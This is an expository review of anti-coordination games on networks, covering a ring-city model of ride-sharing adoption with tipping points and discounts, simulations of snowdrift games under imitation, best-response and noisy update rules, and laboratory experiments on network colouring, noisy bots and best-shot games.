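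The number of users also affects how much adoption a city loses by getting stuck in the partial state. At the lower end of the bistable range, just before the arc would close by itself, the arc is narrowest for intermediate numbers of users, so cities of that size lose the most adoption. With very many users the arc there is wider, so the partial state includes more of the city.

The simulations also show a second, smaller dependence on history. At high β, the width of the arc differs slightly depending on whether β has been rising or falling. This happens because the simulations divide the circle into 360 points, so two users can have exactly the same destination. The effect would disappear on a continuous circle, but the choice between partial and full sharing would remain.

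### Where anti-coordination ends

With 16 users, more sharing can sometimes make joining more attractive. At β = 4, someone who joins when nobody else shares rides alone and gains 1. If exactly one other person shares, with a random destination, the expected gain falls to about −1.5. If all 15 others share and the destinations are evenly spaced, it rises to about 0.2.

The first few sharers therefore make joining less attractive, as in an anti-coordination game. When most people share, additional sharers make joining more attractive, as in a coordination game, because a new sharer with a nearby destination can replace a companion who would have caused a longer detour. Universal adoption can therefore be an equilibrium here, which is impossible in a game that is anti-coordination throughout.

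The ring model sets the inconvenience of company to zero, so it always satisfies the street network's condition for full sharing at unlimited demand. But satisfying this condition may not be enough, because a ring city with many users can still remain in a partial state if it starts there.

### Launching a service

A new service starts with few users, which puts it at a disadvantage in the bistable range. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking in ride-sharing adoption dynamics* points out that interactions among users can then keep the service from reaching full adoption, even if the cars, prices and matching software could support it.

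In the model, a large enough temporary discount could solve this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that both outcomes are stable for β between 5 and 6, and that a service with one sharing arc operates at 5.5. Raising the discount by 5 per cent lowers β to about 5.2, which widens the arc, but it shrinks again when the offer ends. If the company instead raises the discount by 15 per cent, β falls to about 4.8, where the arc has no stable width and grows until it covers the whole ring. The company can then return to the old discount and keep everybody sharing.

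The same mechanism can also hurt the company. If it cuts the original discount by 10 per cent after everyone has started sharing, β rises to about 6.1 and full sharing breaks down. If the company then restores the discount, the city is left with one arc.

An offer also has to last long enough, but the model is little help in choosing a duration because its unit of time has no fixed length in days. The arc will probably close slowly if the discount only just passes the threshold. In the runs with 16 users, the recovery to full sharing took a few dozen units of time, while the arc that grew from low adoption was still settling after hundreds.

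A company could instead raise N, the number of requests that arrive within one matching period, by collecting requests for longer. This doesn't require new customers, but it makes people wait, and the ring model doesn't include waiting time.

Other work supports the idea that sharing improves with scale. In the Manhattan simulations of Shulika and colleagues, six measures of performance improved quickly as demand rose to about 200 trips an hour and only slowly after that. Liu, Devunuri and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Effects in Ridesplitting*, found in Chicago trip records that detours were shorter when more people shared. They also noted that Uber's pooled service operated in just nine American cities and Lyft's in about fifteen, while luxury car services operated in far more. These findings support the part of the argument about detours, but they are not evidence of two stable outcomes,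 since a service can improve steadily with scale without a tipping point.

The tipping point comes even earlier in the carpooling model of Mounmemi, Bertrand and Canalda (2026), *Carbon Pricing, Behavioral Nudges, and Network Effects in Carpooling*. They assume that a user finds a match with probability 1 − e^(−κP), where P is the share of people taking part and κ (kappa) measures how well the platform matches them. Only matched users receive the rewards for carpooling, so when almost nobody takes part, even a generous reward is worth almost nothing and adoption may never take off. On the ring, the first sharers get the whole discount and ride alone, so adoption always starts to rise and the difficulty comes later. Whether a company pays for unmatched requests therefore affects when a launch is likely to stall.

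Evidence from a real subsidy is less encouraging. Laroche and Schemeleva (2025), in *The Effect of public financial incentives*, analysed data from 2020 to 2024 and found that a French subsidy had no significant effect on the number of new long-distance carpool drivers. Transport shortages and seasonal peaks in demand did bring in new drivers. The subsidy may have been too small to pass a tipping point, or drivers may not have cared about it. The study does not test the ring model, because the subsidy went to drivers and the model concerns passengers, but it is a reason for caution about temporary incentives in general.

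### Why compensation between passengers changes nothing

Passengers can share the loss from a detour, but sharing doesn't reduce the total. Suppose β is 3 and two people have destinations 60 degrees apart, which makes the detour 1 unit long. The person who gets out second loses 3 and the other loses nothing. If the first person pays the second 1.5, both lose 1.5.

But before the coin toss, each person already expected to lose 1.5 on average. Each is as likely to make the payment as to receive it, so compensation removes the uncertainty but doesn't change the expected gain from joining. Because users in the model respond only to this expected gain, *Spontaneous symmetry breaking in ride-sharing adoption dynamics* concludes that such payments would not change the adoption dynamics.

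The argument depends on both the coin toss and passengers' indifference to risk. Real passengers may well prefer a certain small loss to a gamble on a large one, and compensation would then make sharing more attractive. On the street network, people with shorter trips get out first, so they would regularly pay people with longer trips, which would change who joins. Money from the company would also have a different effect, because it adds to what passengers receive in total instead of moving money between them.

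Limiting detours does change the expected gain. With two users and the 90-degree limit described earlier, everybody joins up to a β of about 5.4, compared with 1.57 when the company will pair anyone. However, two random destinations are within 90 degrees of each other only half the time, so half the pairs of people who ask to share now ride separately. At any β where everyone would have joined without the limit, fewer people therefore end up sharing.

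### How far the ring resembles a city

Wolf and colleagues call their setting highly simplified. It has one origin, equally popular destinations, identical users and no pickups along the way. A two-dimensional street network with many origins could produce more complicated patterns, and they note that expected detours are already hard to estimate on the ring.

They also concede that differences in income and other social conditions, together with competition from public transport, seem to dominate adoption patterns in real cities. Storch and colleagues say much the same about the street network. The single sharing arc is therefore unlikely to explain the actual pattern of adoption in New York. Wolf and colleagues suggest that bistability might still partly explain why adoption there is low, but they don't test this. A test would need to show that similar places with the same current discount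 have different rates of sharing because of their past, for example because only one of them once had a much larger discount.

The ring-city model leaves out passengers' dislike of riding with strangers, which is its most serious limitation for anyone planning a launch. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that inconvenience and loss of privacy could reduce adoption further. If passengers dislike sharing with a stranger more than they value the normal discount, the street model implies that full sharing cannot last at high demand. A generous introductory offer would then fill the shared cars only until it ended.

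## Simulations of other networks and updating rules

Each ride-sharing city has one layout, and its users adjust by replicator dynamics. Other simulations keep the anti-coordination game but change the network, the rule people use to revise their choices, or both. Their results depend on the rule at least as much as on the network.

### Counting the equilibria

Xia and colleagues counted the equilibria of coordination and anti-coordination games on networks of 30 people with an average of four neighbours each, with τ at 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49. In one set of networks, they varied clustering (how often two people who share a neighbour are also neighbours of each other) by rewiring a regular ring without changing anyone's number of links. In another set, they varied how concentrated links were on a few hubs. They generated 50 networks for each setting.

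Comparing the three thresholds can test the effect of τ only in the networks with hubs, where degrees differ. In the rewired rings, everyone has exactly four neighbours, and at all three values of τ a person joins if at most one neighbour has joined.

Networks with more clustering had more equilibria in anti-coordination games and fewer in coordination games. For example, if four people are all linked to one another and τ is 0.37, the coordination game has two equilibria, because all four must do the same thing. The anti-coordination game has six, because exactly two people join and they can be any two of the four. A tightly linked group in an anti-coordination game always contains both joiners and non-joiners, and there are many ways to assign those roles.

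This is only a tendency. Of the two six-person networks compared earlier, the pair of linked triangles has six anti-coordination equilibria at τ = 0.37, and the network of two groups with every link between them has two, as expected. But the triangles also have more coordination equilibria, four against two. Xia and colleagues mention networks like the two-group one as an exception.

Hubs reduce the number of equilibria in both games, because once the hubs have chosen, most other people have only one good reply. To see this more exactly, Xia and colleagues worked out a family of networks in which hubs stand in a row and each has its own followers with no other links. With 50 people and τ at 0.37, the counts are:

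| Network | Coordination equilibria | Anti-coordination equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Star with one hub | 2 | 2 |
| Row of eight hubs with five or six followers each | 256 | 256 |
| Row of people without followers | 2 | 1,221,537 |

In the middle case, each hub has more followers than it has neighbouring hubs, so it can settle either way whatever the other hubs do. The eight hubs can therefore settle in 2^8 = 256 ways. In the plain row, no two neighbours both join, and everyone who stays out has at least one neighbour who joins. This leaves one or two non-joiners between each joiner and the next, and each extra person in the row increases the number of possible arrangements by about 32 per cent.

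But all of those 1.2 million equilibria have between 17 and 25 joiners, so the total can be fairly predictable even when there are too many equilibria to predict who joins.

The table also shows how the number of equilibria changes with average path length, which Xia and colleagues define as the average number of links from a person to whoever is furthest away. As path length grows, the number of anti-coordination equilibria keeps rising, while the number of coordination equilibria rises and then falls. They present path length as a single measure that captures the effects of both clustering and hubs. It summarises their data well, but they never varied it separately from clustering and hubs, so it may not be what causes these changes.

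### Settling and being disturbed

Xia and colleagues ran best-response dynamics 30 million times per network, with players' initial actions set by coin toss. In coordination games, play usually ended with everyone choosing the favoured action. In anti-coordination games, a particular outcome came up often only if the network had hubs, and in that outcome the hubs chose one action while nearly everyone else chose the other. Without hubs, no outcome was much more likely than the rest.

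Settling time was the number of switches before play stopped. In anti-coordination games, it fell as path length or clustering grew, and it rose with hubs. If five people in a row have all joined, for instance, play can stop as soon as the second and fourth leave. In coordination games, longer paths meant more switches, because an action has to spread from person to person and some people switch twice on the way.

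Simulations to test robustness added one random link to a network at equilibrium and counted the switches that followed. Anti-coordination games usually needed more switches to settle again than coordination games did. A new link does nothing to a group that already agrees, but in an anti-coordination game it may connect two people who are doing the same thing. Networks with hubs changed less, because one more link barely matters to someone who already has many.

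Adding one link can even reverse everyone's choice if people have different thresholds. Suppose there are two groups of five, and each person is linked to everyone in the other group but to no one in their own. People on the left join if fewer than 90 per cent of their neighbours have joined, and people on the right join if fewer than 10 per cent have. At first everyone on the right has joined and everyone on the left has stayed out. Then two people on the left become neighbours. Each now sees five joiners out of six, or 83 per cent, so one of them joins. People on the right now see one joiner out of five, which is above their 10 per cent threshold, so they leave, and the rest of the left then joins.

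### Copying successful neighbours

In best-response dynamics, people work out which choice would benefit them most. Under imitation, they copy neighbours who are doing better. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli applied an imitation rule to the snowdrift game on a lattice, a regular grid of players, and found that spatial structure often reduced cooperation. The result, reviewed in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005), surprised people in the field because spatial structure was known to help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by refusing to cooperate.

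If getting home is worth b and clearing the road costs c, the share of shovellers in a well-mixed crowd is τ = 1 − ρ, where ρ = c/(2b − c) is the cost ratio. With the earlier payoffs, b is 4 and c is 2, so ρ is 1/3 and two-thirds shovel.

In the simulation, a player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen neighbour and may copy that neighbour's action if the neighbour earned more. The player is more likely to switch when the difference is larger. Except at very small cost ratios, fewer players shovelled on the lattice than in the well-mixed population, and at high cost ratios shovelling on the lattice died out.

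Shovelling can die out on a grid when only one player shovels. Suppose b is 4, c is 3.5, and the shoveller has four neighbours. The shoveller gets 0.5 from each of them, or 2 in total, while each neighbour gets 4 from the shoveller and nothing from anyone else. The shoveller therefore copies the better-off neighbours, and then everybody gets nothing. Any player would gain 2 by starting to shovel, but players only copy their neighbours, and none of them shovels. With four neighbours, a lone shoveller earns less than each neighbour whenever ρ is above 0.6.

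Imitation can therefore stop at universal refusal, although that is never an equilibrium of the game.

Cooperators survive in large, compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma but form thin filaments in the snowdrift game. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, shows how a broad stripe of cooperators changes at a cost ratio close to the point of extinction. The cooperators first grow branches into the surrounding territory, and some of these break off. Defectors then enter through the ragged edge and reduce the stripe to something like a skeleton. Doebeli and Hauert argue that the long, ragged boundary gives defectors more cooperators to exploit.

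### How far the result depends on the rule

The tutorial reports the same result on lattices with different numbers of neighbours, both when players update together and when they update one at a time. Doebeli and Hauert also call the result robust to changes in the update rule, but later work contradicts that claim.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 10,000 players on lattices with four, six or eight neighbours per player, and on random networks with the same numbers of neighbours. When players copied a better-earning neighbour with a probability that grew with the difference in earnings, cooperation in the snowdrift game fell, as Hauert and Doebeli had found. When players always copied their highest-earning neighbour, cooperation rose on lattices with six or eight neighbours. An earlier study that reported that space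 helps cooperation in this game had used this second rule.

Comparing lattices with random networks separates the effect of having few neighbours from the effect of having neighbours who are linked to one another. The two kinds of network gave similar results with four neighbours but clearly different results with six or eight. The lattices with six and eight neighbours contain triangles and the one with four does not, so Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering. Rewiring a few links at random changed almost nothing, because most of the triangles remained.

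They also quote a formula by Ohtsuki and Nowak for random networks where everyone has k neighbours and payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy. For the snowdrift game, one version of imitation gives

share of joiners = τ + (2τ − 1)/(k − 2),

cut off at 0 and 1. Local imitation thus exaggerates whatever the crowd would do, raising adoption when τ is above one half and lowering it when τ is below.

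Best responders do the reverse. Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, put them on a grid of 100 by 100 and updated them one at a time. Some people joined at every cost ratio they tried. With eight neighbours, the shares compare as follows:

| | τ = 0.8 (joining is cheap) | τ = 0.2 (joining is costly) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed crowd | 80% | 20% |
| Weak imitation on a random network, by the formula | 90% | 10% |
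| Best response on the grid, simulated | about 70% | about 30% |

Small neighbourhoods move adoption among best responders towards 50 per cent, as on the ring. At τ = 0.9, a person with eight neighbours joins unless all eight have joined, so every joiner must have at least one neighbour who has not. In the repeating patterns that Sysi-Aho and colleagues examined, this keeps adoption between 75 and 89 per cent. Adoption also changes in steps as τ varies, because a person can only have a whole number of neighbours who have joined.

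Smaller changes to the imitation models also affect cooperation. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, notes that cooperation does slightly better when a player dies first and its neighbours compete for the empty place than when a successful player reproduces first and replaces a neighbour. In the first case the competitors are usually not neighbours, so a cooperator has not been raising its rival's payoff. Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008), in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*, found that empty sites and random movement can remove the harm that spatial structure does to cooperation in the snowdrift game. *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation* (2008) cites work in which networks with large hubs favour cooperation in both games.

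The claim that space lowers adoption therefore applies only to one family of copying rules on fairly regular networks. Roca and colleagues doubt that general laws exist here and recommend modelling each practical case closely.

### Adding mistakes

Real people do not always choose what pays most. The logit rule allows for this by giving a person who would gain g by switching a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−g/K))

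of doing so. K measures noise. When it is close to zero, people almost always make the better choice, and when it is very large they toss a coin.

Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*, applied this rule on a square grid where each player has four neighbours. A player gets 1 from each neighbour who makes the opposite choice and nothing from the others, so τ is 1/2. At low noise the players form a chessboard pattern, with joiners on one colour and non-joiners on the other. Above a critical level of noise the pattern disappears, and players on both colours join half the time.

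Physicists study the same mathematics in antiferromagnets, materials in which neighbouring atoms tend to point in opposite directions, with temperature in the place of noise. The comparison is useful because Lars Onsager solved the magnetic model exactly in 1944. His solution, which the simulations match, puts the critical noise at K = 1/ln(1 + √2), or about 1.13, and gives these figures:

| K | Chance that someone who differs from all four neighbours switches | Share joining on each colour |
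|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | over 99.9% and under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 96% and 4% |
| 1.1 | 2.6% | 89% and 11% |
| 1.2 | 3.4% | 50% and 50% |

A slight increase in the noise in players' choices can thus turn a split state into a uniform one. It also makes randomising stable by damping small differences between neighbours, much as crowding within a place did in the model of places. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) reports the same kind of transition over a wide range of payoffs, including in games with more than two actions.

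A little noise also helps the chessboard form. From a random start, part of the grid usually settles with joiners on the black squares and another part with joiners on the white. People along the boundary may match one neighbour and differ from three, so they have no reason to move. When Szabó and colleagues allowed only moves that raised the player's own payoff, the grid soon froze into this patchwork. When they allowed occasional harmful moves, the boundaries shifted and the patches merged. This is slow, since halving the remaining loss takes about four times as long. If two neighbours could choose together to raise their joint payoff, the patches kept growing even without harmful moves.

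Imitation never produced the chessboard pattern. In a perfect chessboard, each player does the opposite of all four neighbours, so copying any one of them makes the player match them all. The player and its neighbours also earn the same, so under the imitation rule that Szabó and colleagues used, the player copies a neighbour half the time.

### Grids with triangles

A chessboard pattern, in which every player differs from all neighbours, can form only on a bipartite network. Amaral, Perc and colleagues (2017), in *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration*, ran the snowdrift game on a triangular grid, where everyone has six neighbours and this pattern is impossible. Under the logit rule with little noise, players settled into a honeycomb in which one player in three differs from all six neighbours, while each of the others matches three and differs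 from three.

Adoption should be two-thirds when τ is above 1/2, because the players in the awkward positions join, and one-third when τ is below 1/2, because they stay out. The simulations gave about 65 and 35 per cent. On the square grid adoption was 50 per cent throughout, so the triangles make adoption respond to payoffs, but only in a single jump as τ crosses 1/2. About 35 per cent of links connected players who made the same choice, close to the minimum of one-third. Under imitation the figure was around 60 per cent, higher than the 50 per cent expected if players chose at random.

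Small irregularities in the grid disrupt these patterns. Amaral and colleagues gradually removed diagonal links to turn the triangular grid into a square one. The jump disappeared once a few links were gone, and the full chessboard appeared only when no diagonals remained. Few real neighbourhoods are regular enough for either pattern to extend across a whole town.

Amaral and colleagues also say that the honeycomb gives the highest total payoff, but this does not hold for the shovelling payoffs. A pair with at least one shoveller gets 2b − c in total, and a pair with none gets nothing. When only a third of people shovel, a third of the links connect two non-shovellers, so the total would be higher if everyone shovelled. The comparison with magnets can therefore be used to predict what people choose, but not how well off they are.

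### Working back from the pattern to the rule

On a regular grid with known payoffs, the pattern of choices is a clue to the updating rule. Large areas of alternating choices suggest that people respond to what their neighbours do and seldom make mistakes, while thin filaments of joiners suggest copying. Outside a simulation, the payoffs are usually unknown, and the same share of joiners can fit several rules. For example, if everyone has eight neighbours and 30 per cent of people join, they could be a well-mixed crowd with τ at 0.3, best responders with τ at about 0.2, or weak imitators with τ at 0.35.

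The rules also require different information. A best responder needs to know only what the neighbours chose and the payoff each choice would bring. Xia and colleagues point out that an imitator must also know how well the neighbours did. A household can often see whether the people next door have joined a scheme, but not whether they are satisfied with the decision. That makes some forms of imitation less plausible for such goods, although people may also copy their neighbours without knowing their payoffs. Simulations cannot establish which rule people follow, because the programmer chooses the rule. Finding out requires records of what individuals saw before each choice and what they then did.

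## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, researchers can record what each person saw before every choice, and they can change the network while keeping the people and payoffs the same. In some experiments, players only have to differ from their neighbours. In others, joining and staying out pay differently, so players also have to settle who gets the lower payoff.

### Colouring a network of 38 people

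Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, gave each of 38 students one node of a network. The students could change their node's colour whenever they liked, and had 300 seconds to give every node a different colour from all its neighbours. They had the fewest colours that made this possible, two on the bipartite networks and three or four on the others.

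Four of the networks were rings, three of them with extra links. The other two grew by preferential attachment, in which each newcomer is more likely to link to people who already have many links, so a few people become hubs.

The students solved 31 of the 38 trials, taking 82 seconds on average when they succeeded. In the table, an unsolved trial counts as 300 seconds, and distance is the average number of links on the shortest route between two people. The last column gives the results of a simple computer program that tried the same task.

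| Network | Colours | Distance | Trials solved | Average seconds | Colour changes by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ring | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Hubs, two links per newcomer | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
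| Hubs, three links per newcomer | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

A two-colour ring has only two solutions, each the reverse of the other. If part of the ring settles on one solution and the rest on the other, two neighbours have the same colour wherever the parts meet. When one of them switches, she matches her other neighbour, so the conflict only moves one place along the ring. It disappears when it meets another conflict, which may be many people away. Extra links shorten this distance, and Kearns and colleagues give this as the reason students solved the denser rings faster, even though each student had more neighbours to differ from.

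Under best-response dynamics with τ at 1/2, someone on a plain ring with one matching neighbour faces a tie and doesn't switch, so play can stop while some neighbours still match. The students had a reason to keep switching, because anyone who still matched a neighbour at the end earned nothing. The results were similar in both sessions, although in one everyone earned $5 if the whole group succeeded, and in the other each student earned $5 for differing from all their neighbours when the trial ended.

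The program picked a random person with a conflict and gave them an unused colour, or any colour if there was no unused one. It did poorly on the rings, which the students solved easily, so the students must have been using a different method. In 39 of the exit surveys, students mentioned trying to avoid conflicts with well-connected neighbours. If most people give way to the leaders, the leaders can keep their colours while everyone else adjusts. That may be why the ring with two leaders was the easiest network.

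### Seeing the whole network

In most trials, students saw only their neighbours' colours, sometimes with the number of links each neighbour had. In the rest, they saw the whole network. Seeing the whole network helped a great deal on the rings. The group quickly settled on one of the two solutions, whereas with a local view it often swung back and forth between them.

On the hub networks, the students failed in all four trials in which they could see the whole network. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the students had too much to take in, or that they watched distant parts of the network and neglected their own, but four trials are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

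Those four failures also make the hub networks look harder than they were. Of the other eight trials, the students solved all four on the four-colour hub network, in about 82 seconds on average, and two of the four on the three-colour one. So only the three-colour network was clearly difficult for people with a local view.

Students also switched to a colour that created a conflict 181 times, or nearly five times per trial, when they had no conflicts and had had at least two seconds to notice this. Many said in the surveys that they did this to get the group moving when it seemed stuck. Kearns and colleagues compare the habit to the random noise that programmers add to optimisation methods, but this experiment could not show whether these switches helped.

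### Do long-distance links help?

Four years later, an experiment from the same university produced a seemingly opposite result about links. Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, first arranged 36 students in six groups of six. Each student was linked to everyone else in their group, and five more links joined the groups in a chain. The researchers then moved a growing share of the links inside groups to random places.

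The students solved all 18 colouring trials within the three minutes allowed, but they took longer when at least 40 per cent of those links had moved than when at most 20 per cent had. They also played a coordination game on the same 18 networks, in which everybody had to agree on one colour, and there the long-distance links helped.

The two colouring experiments differ in several ways at once:

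| | Kearns and colleagues, rings | Judd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Ring of 38 | Chain of six groups of six |
| Change to the network | More links | Same number of links, moved |
| Colours | Always 2 | 6 at the start, then the fewest each network needed |
| Solutions at the start | 2 | More than 10^16 |
| Pay for success | $5, by group or individually | $2 each if the group succeeded |
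| Effect of long-distance links | Faster | Slower |

Pay is an unlikely explanation, because neither experiment paid more on some networks than on others. The number of solutions is a better explanation. In the chain of groups, the members of each group can share out the six colours among themselves in 720 ways, and only one member has to watch anyone outside, so the groups can solve six small problems almost separately. Moving links makes those problems depend on each other. On the ring, all 38 students must fit the same one of two patterns, so they face one large problem from the start. The extra links leave both patterns in place and shorten the distances between people in the network.

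The results therefore do not conflict, although no experiment has varied the number of colours and the type of network separately. Judd and colleagues note that McCubbins, Paturi and Weller (2009) also found that added links made colouring easier. Israeli, McCubbins and colleagues (2010) describe paid experiments of this kind on networks where two colours are enough, as on the rings. Joining a shared service is also a choice between two actions, so the ring results are more relevant to adoption, at least where the network is bipartite.

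In their colouring trials, Judd and colleagues moved the same 36 people to different network positions from trial to trial and measured each player's influence by how often neighbours took up the player's colour soon afterwards. Some people consistently had more influence than others, whatever their position, and a player's number of links made no detectable difference. Players who changed colour less often had more influence.

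### Slightly random bots

If people can free a stuck group by creating conflicts on purpose, a program might do it more reliably. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games on hub networks of 20 nodes. Each game used three colours and had a five-minute limit. According to the paper's supplementary information, each person earned $2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as the group took longer.

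These games often stall when no player with a conflict can do better by changing colour alone. For example, two neighbours may both be green while each also has one orange and one purple neighbour, so any of the three colours would match somebody. The group can finish from such a position only if someone makes a move that brings no immediate benefit.

In 180 of the games, the researchers replaced three of the 20 people with bots without telling the others. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour that reduced its conflicts, if there was one. Some bots always followed this rule, some chose a colour at random 10 per cent of the time, and some did so 30 per cent of the time. The researchers put the bots in the three best-connected positions, the three least-connected positions or three random ones.

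Only one of the nine combinations made a significant difference:

| | Games solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 of 30 | 232 seconds |
| Three central bots with 10 per cent noise | 17 of 20 | 103 seconds |

With so few games, the gap in solved games could easily be luck. The difference in time is stronger evidence. Its p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the bots had no effect, is 0.015, but with nine comparisons, at least one value that low would occur by chance roughly one time in eight. Luck is less likely because a single test across all the conditions gave a p-value of 0.024, and because another 340 people solved the same 20 networks about as quickly when they knew that three of the players were bots.

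The middle level of noise, 10 per cent, seems to have worked because it reduced both the number of conflicts and how long the unresolvable ones lasted, including on links between people who had no bot as a neighbour. Central bots without noise also reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer, while those with 30 per cent noise shortened the unresolvable conflicts but caused more conflicts overall. The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours.

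In another 20 games, the researchers calculated a full solution beforehand and gave the three best-connected nodes fixed colours from that solution. These groups were not clearly faster or slower than the groups with noisy bots, even though the bots used only their neighbours' colours.

The number of solutions mattered here too. It ranged from six, a single pattern with the colours renamed, to 13,824. Groups without bots did better on networks with more solutions, and bots helped most on networks with few. This fits the explanation of why colouring is easy in a chain of nearly separate groups.

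Simulations without people give similar results. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* reports that a group of simple programs needs some randomness to find a solution but never settles if there is too much. In the snowdrift simulations on a grid, a few harmful moves let patches of the chessboard pattern merge. The best amount of randomness probably differs between networks. In a commentary on the bot experiment, the economist Simon Gächter suggested varying the position of the noisy players and the rewards for local and group success.

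### Who joins when one joiner is enough

Players in a colouring game have a common interest, because no colour costs more than another. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, studied a game in which each player would rather have a neighbour join than join themselves. A player who joins gets 50 for certain. A player who stays out gets 100 if at least one neighbour joins and nothing otherwise. Economists call this a best-shot game. The earlier example of a star, where either the centre or the outer five join, has the same structure.

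One of the networks is a triangle with two tails. B, C and D are the corners, A has a link only to B, and E has a link only to D. This network has three pure equilibria:

| Who joins | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and E | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 350 |
| B and E | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 400 |
| A and D | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| **Share who joined in the experiment** | 95% | 9% | 68% | 11% | 91% | |

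Forty students at the University of Innsbruck played 40 rounds, knowing the full network and their place in it. In each round they played in new groups of five, on this network or one of two others with one link fewer. On all three networks, they moved towards the equilibrium in which A, C and E join, although it earns the group 50 less than the best one. Overall, 88 per cent of their choices fitted this equilibrium, and the share of groups in which all five members' choices fitted it rose from 37 per cent in the first 20 rounds to 68 per cent in the last 20. Familiarity does not explain this, because the students never settled on B and E joining, which is also an equilibrium on all three networks.

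According to Charness and colleagues, the students gave up an eighth of the possible total for an arrangement in which one person's mistake hurts only that person. Suppose A, C and E should join, but A forgets. A gets nothing that round, but B still has C as a joining neighbour, and only A has a reason to change. If instead B and E should join and B forgets, A, B and C all get nothing. All three now have a reason to join next time, so the group may end up with too many joiners or in a different equilibrium.

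Theory offers some support for this. Charness and colleagues cite a proof by Boncinelli and Pin (2012) that the equilibria with the most joiners are the ones that last if joiners make mistakes much more often than free-riders do. If the two groups make mistakes about equally often, the proof does not single out any equilibrium.

These choices also fit a simpler description, that people with many links leave the work to people with few. B and D, who each have three links on the triangle network, almost always stayed out.

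### When people know only how many links they have

In other sessions, the students knew how many neighbours they had but not which of the three networks they were on. They also knew the probability of the triangle network, which was either 20 or 80 per cent. The other two networks, which were equally likely, were a line from A to E and a network in which B was linked to A, C and D, and D was also linked to E.

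With so little information, people can base their choice only on their number of links, and if everyone with the same number makes the same choice, only one pure equilibrium remains. Staying out is better than joining if the chance that at least one neighbour joins is above one half. That chance rises with the number of links. If each neighbour joined with probability 0.4, it would be 40 per cent with one link, 64 per cent with two and 78 per cent with three. People with few links therefore join because they cannot rely on a neighbour to do so.

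The full calculation takes account of how many links the neighbours are likely to have, and of the choices those neighbours will make as a result:

| Chance of the triangle network | Own links | Expected payoff from staying out | Better choice | Share who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | Join | 95% |
| 20% | 2 | 67 | Stay out | 28% |
| 20% | 3 | 100 | Stay out | 1% |
| 80% | 1 | 14 | Join | 93% |
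| 80% | 2 | 33 | Join | 60% |
| 80% | 3 | 100 | Stay out | 10% |

Joining always earns 50, so a person with two links loses about 17 on average by choosing wrongly, and everyone else loses at least 36. The students made most of their mistakes where they had little to lose, as the logit rule assumes. Those with two links also responded in the right direction to the odds of the triangle network. When that network is unlikely, a person with two links probably has a neighbour with only one, who will join, but when it is likely, both neighbours probably have three links and will stay out.

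Choices that are good for each person can still add up to a poor result for the group. If the network turns out to be the line, all five people should join when the triangle had an 80 per cent chance, for a total of 250, although two joiners would have given 400. When the triangle had a 20 per cent chance, only the two people at the ends of the line should join, and the person in the middle gets nothing. Not knowing which network they are in makes each person's decision simpler but leaves some neighbourhoods with too many joiners and others with none.

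Uncertainty about the network did more harm in a coordination game on the same networks. Players earned 50 for staying out, or 33 for each neighbour who joined if they joined themselves. On the triangle network, B, C and D could earn 67 each if all three joined, and they joined about three-quarters of the time when they knew the network. When people knew only that the triangle network was 95 per cent likely, those with two or three links joined about as often at first. By the last round, their estimated rate had fallen to about 40 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent among people who were certain of the network.

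### Unequal positions and a sense of fairness

Many people dislike unequal outcomes, so they might share the work more evenly than selfish players would. Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues tested this in *Social preferences on networks* (2024), with data from 120 students who played at Utrecht University in 2008. Each student chose how much to contribute, and a neighbour's contribution was as good as their own. A selfish player would want their own and their neighbours' contributions to total 12. Students watched one another's contributions and payoffs change on screen, and could adjust their own contributions until the round stopped at a random moment between 30 and 90 seconds.

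One of the networks was a star with three outer people. Under the payoff rule, its two specialised equilibria pay:

| Who contributes 12 | Centre gets | Each outer person gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the centre | 144 | 204 | 756 |
| The three outer people | 232 | 144 | 664 |

None of the 120 rounds on the star ended with only the centre contributing. About 16 per cent ended with the outer people contributing exactly 12 each and the centre nothing. Most of the rest were less exact, but in 99 per cent of all rounds the centre earned at least as much as some outer person. The students therefore moved towards the outcome that theory had identified as the stable one, which is the more unequal of the two and has lower total earnings.

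Rezaei and colleagues argue that a dislike of inequality can strengthen this pattern. Suppose the person at the centre contributes everything and resents earning less than the others. She cuts her contribution a little, the outer people contribute more to make up for it, and she can then cut again, until they contribute everything. She then earns more than they do and may feel guilty. But if she contributes a little, they can respond by contributing less, so her help does little to reduce the inequality unless she cares a great deal about it.

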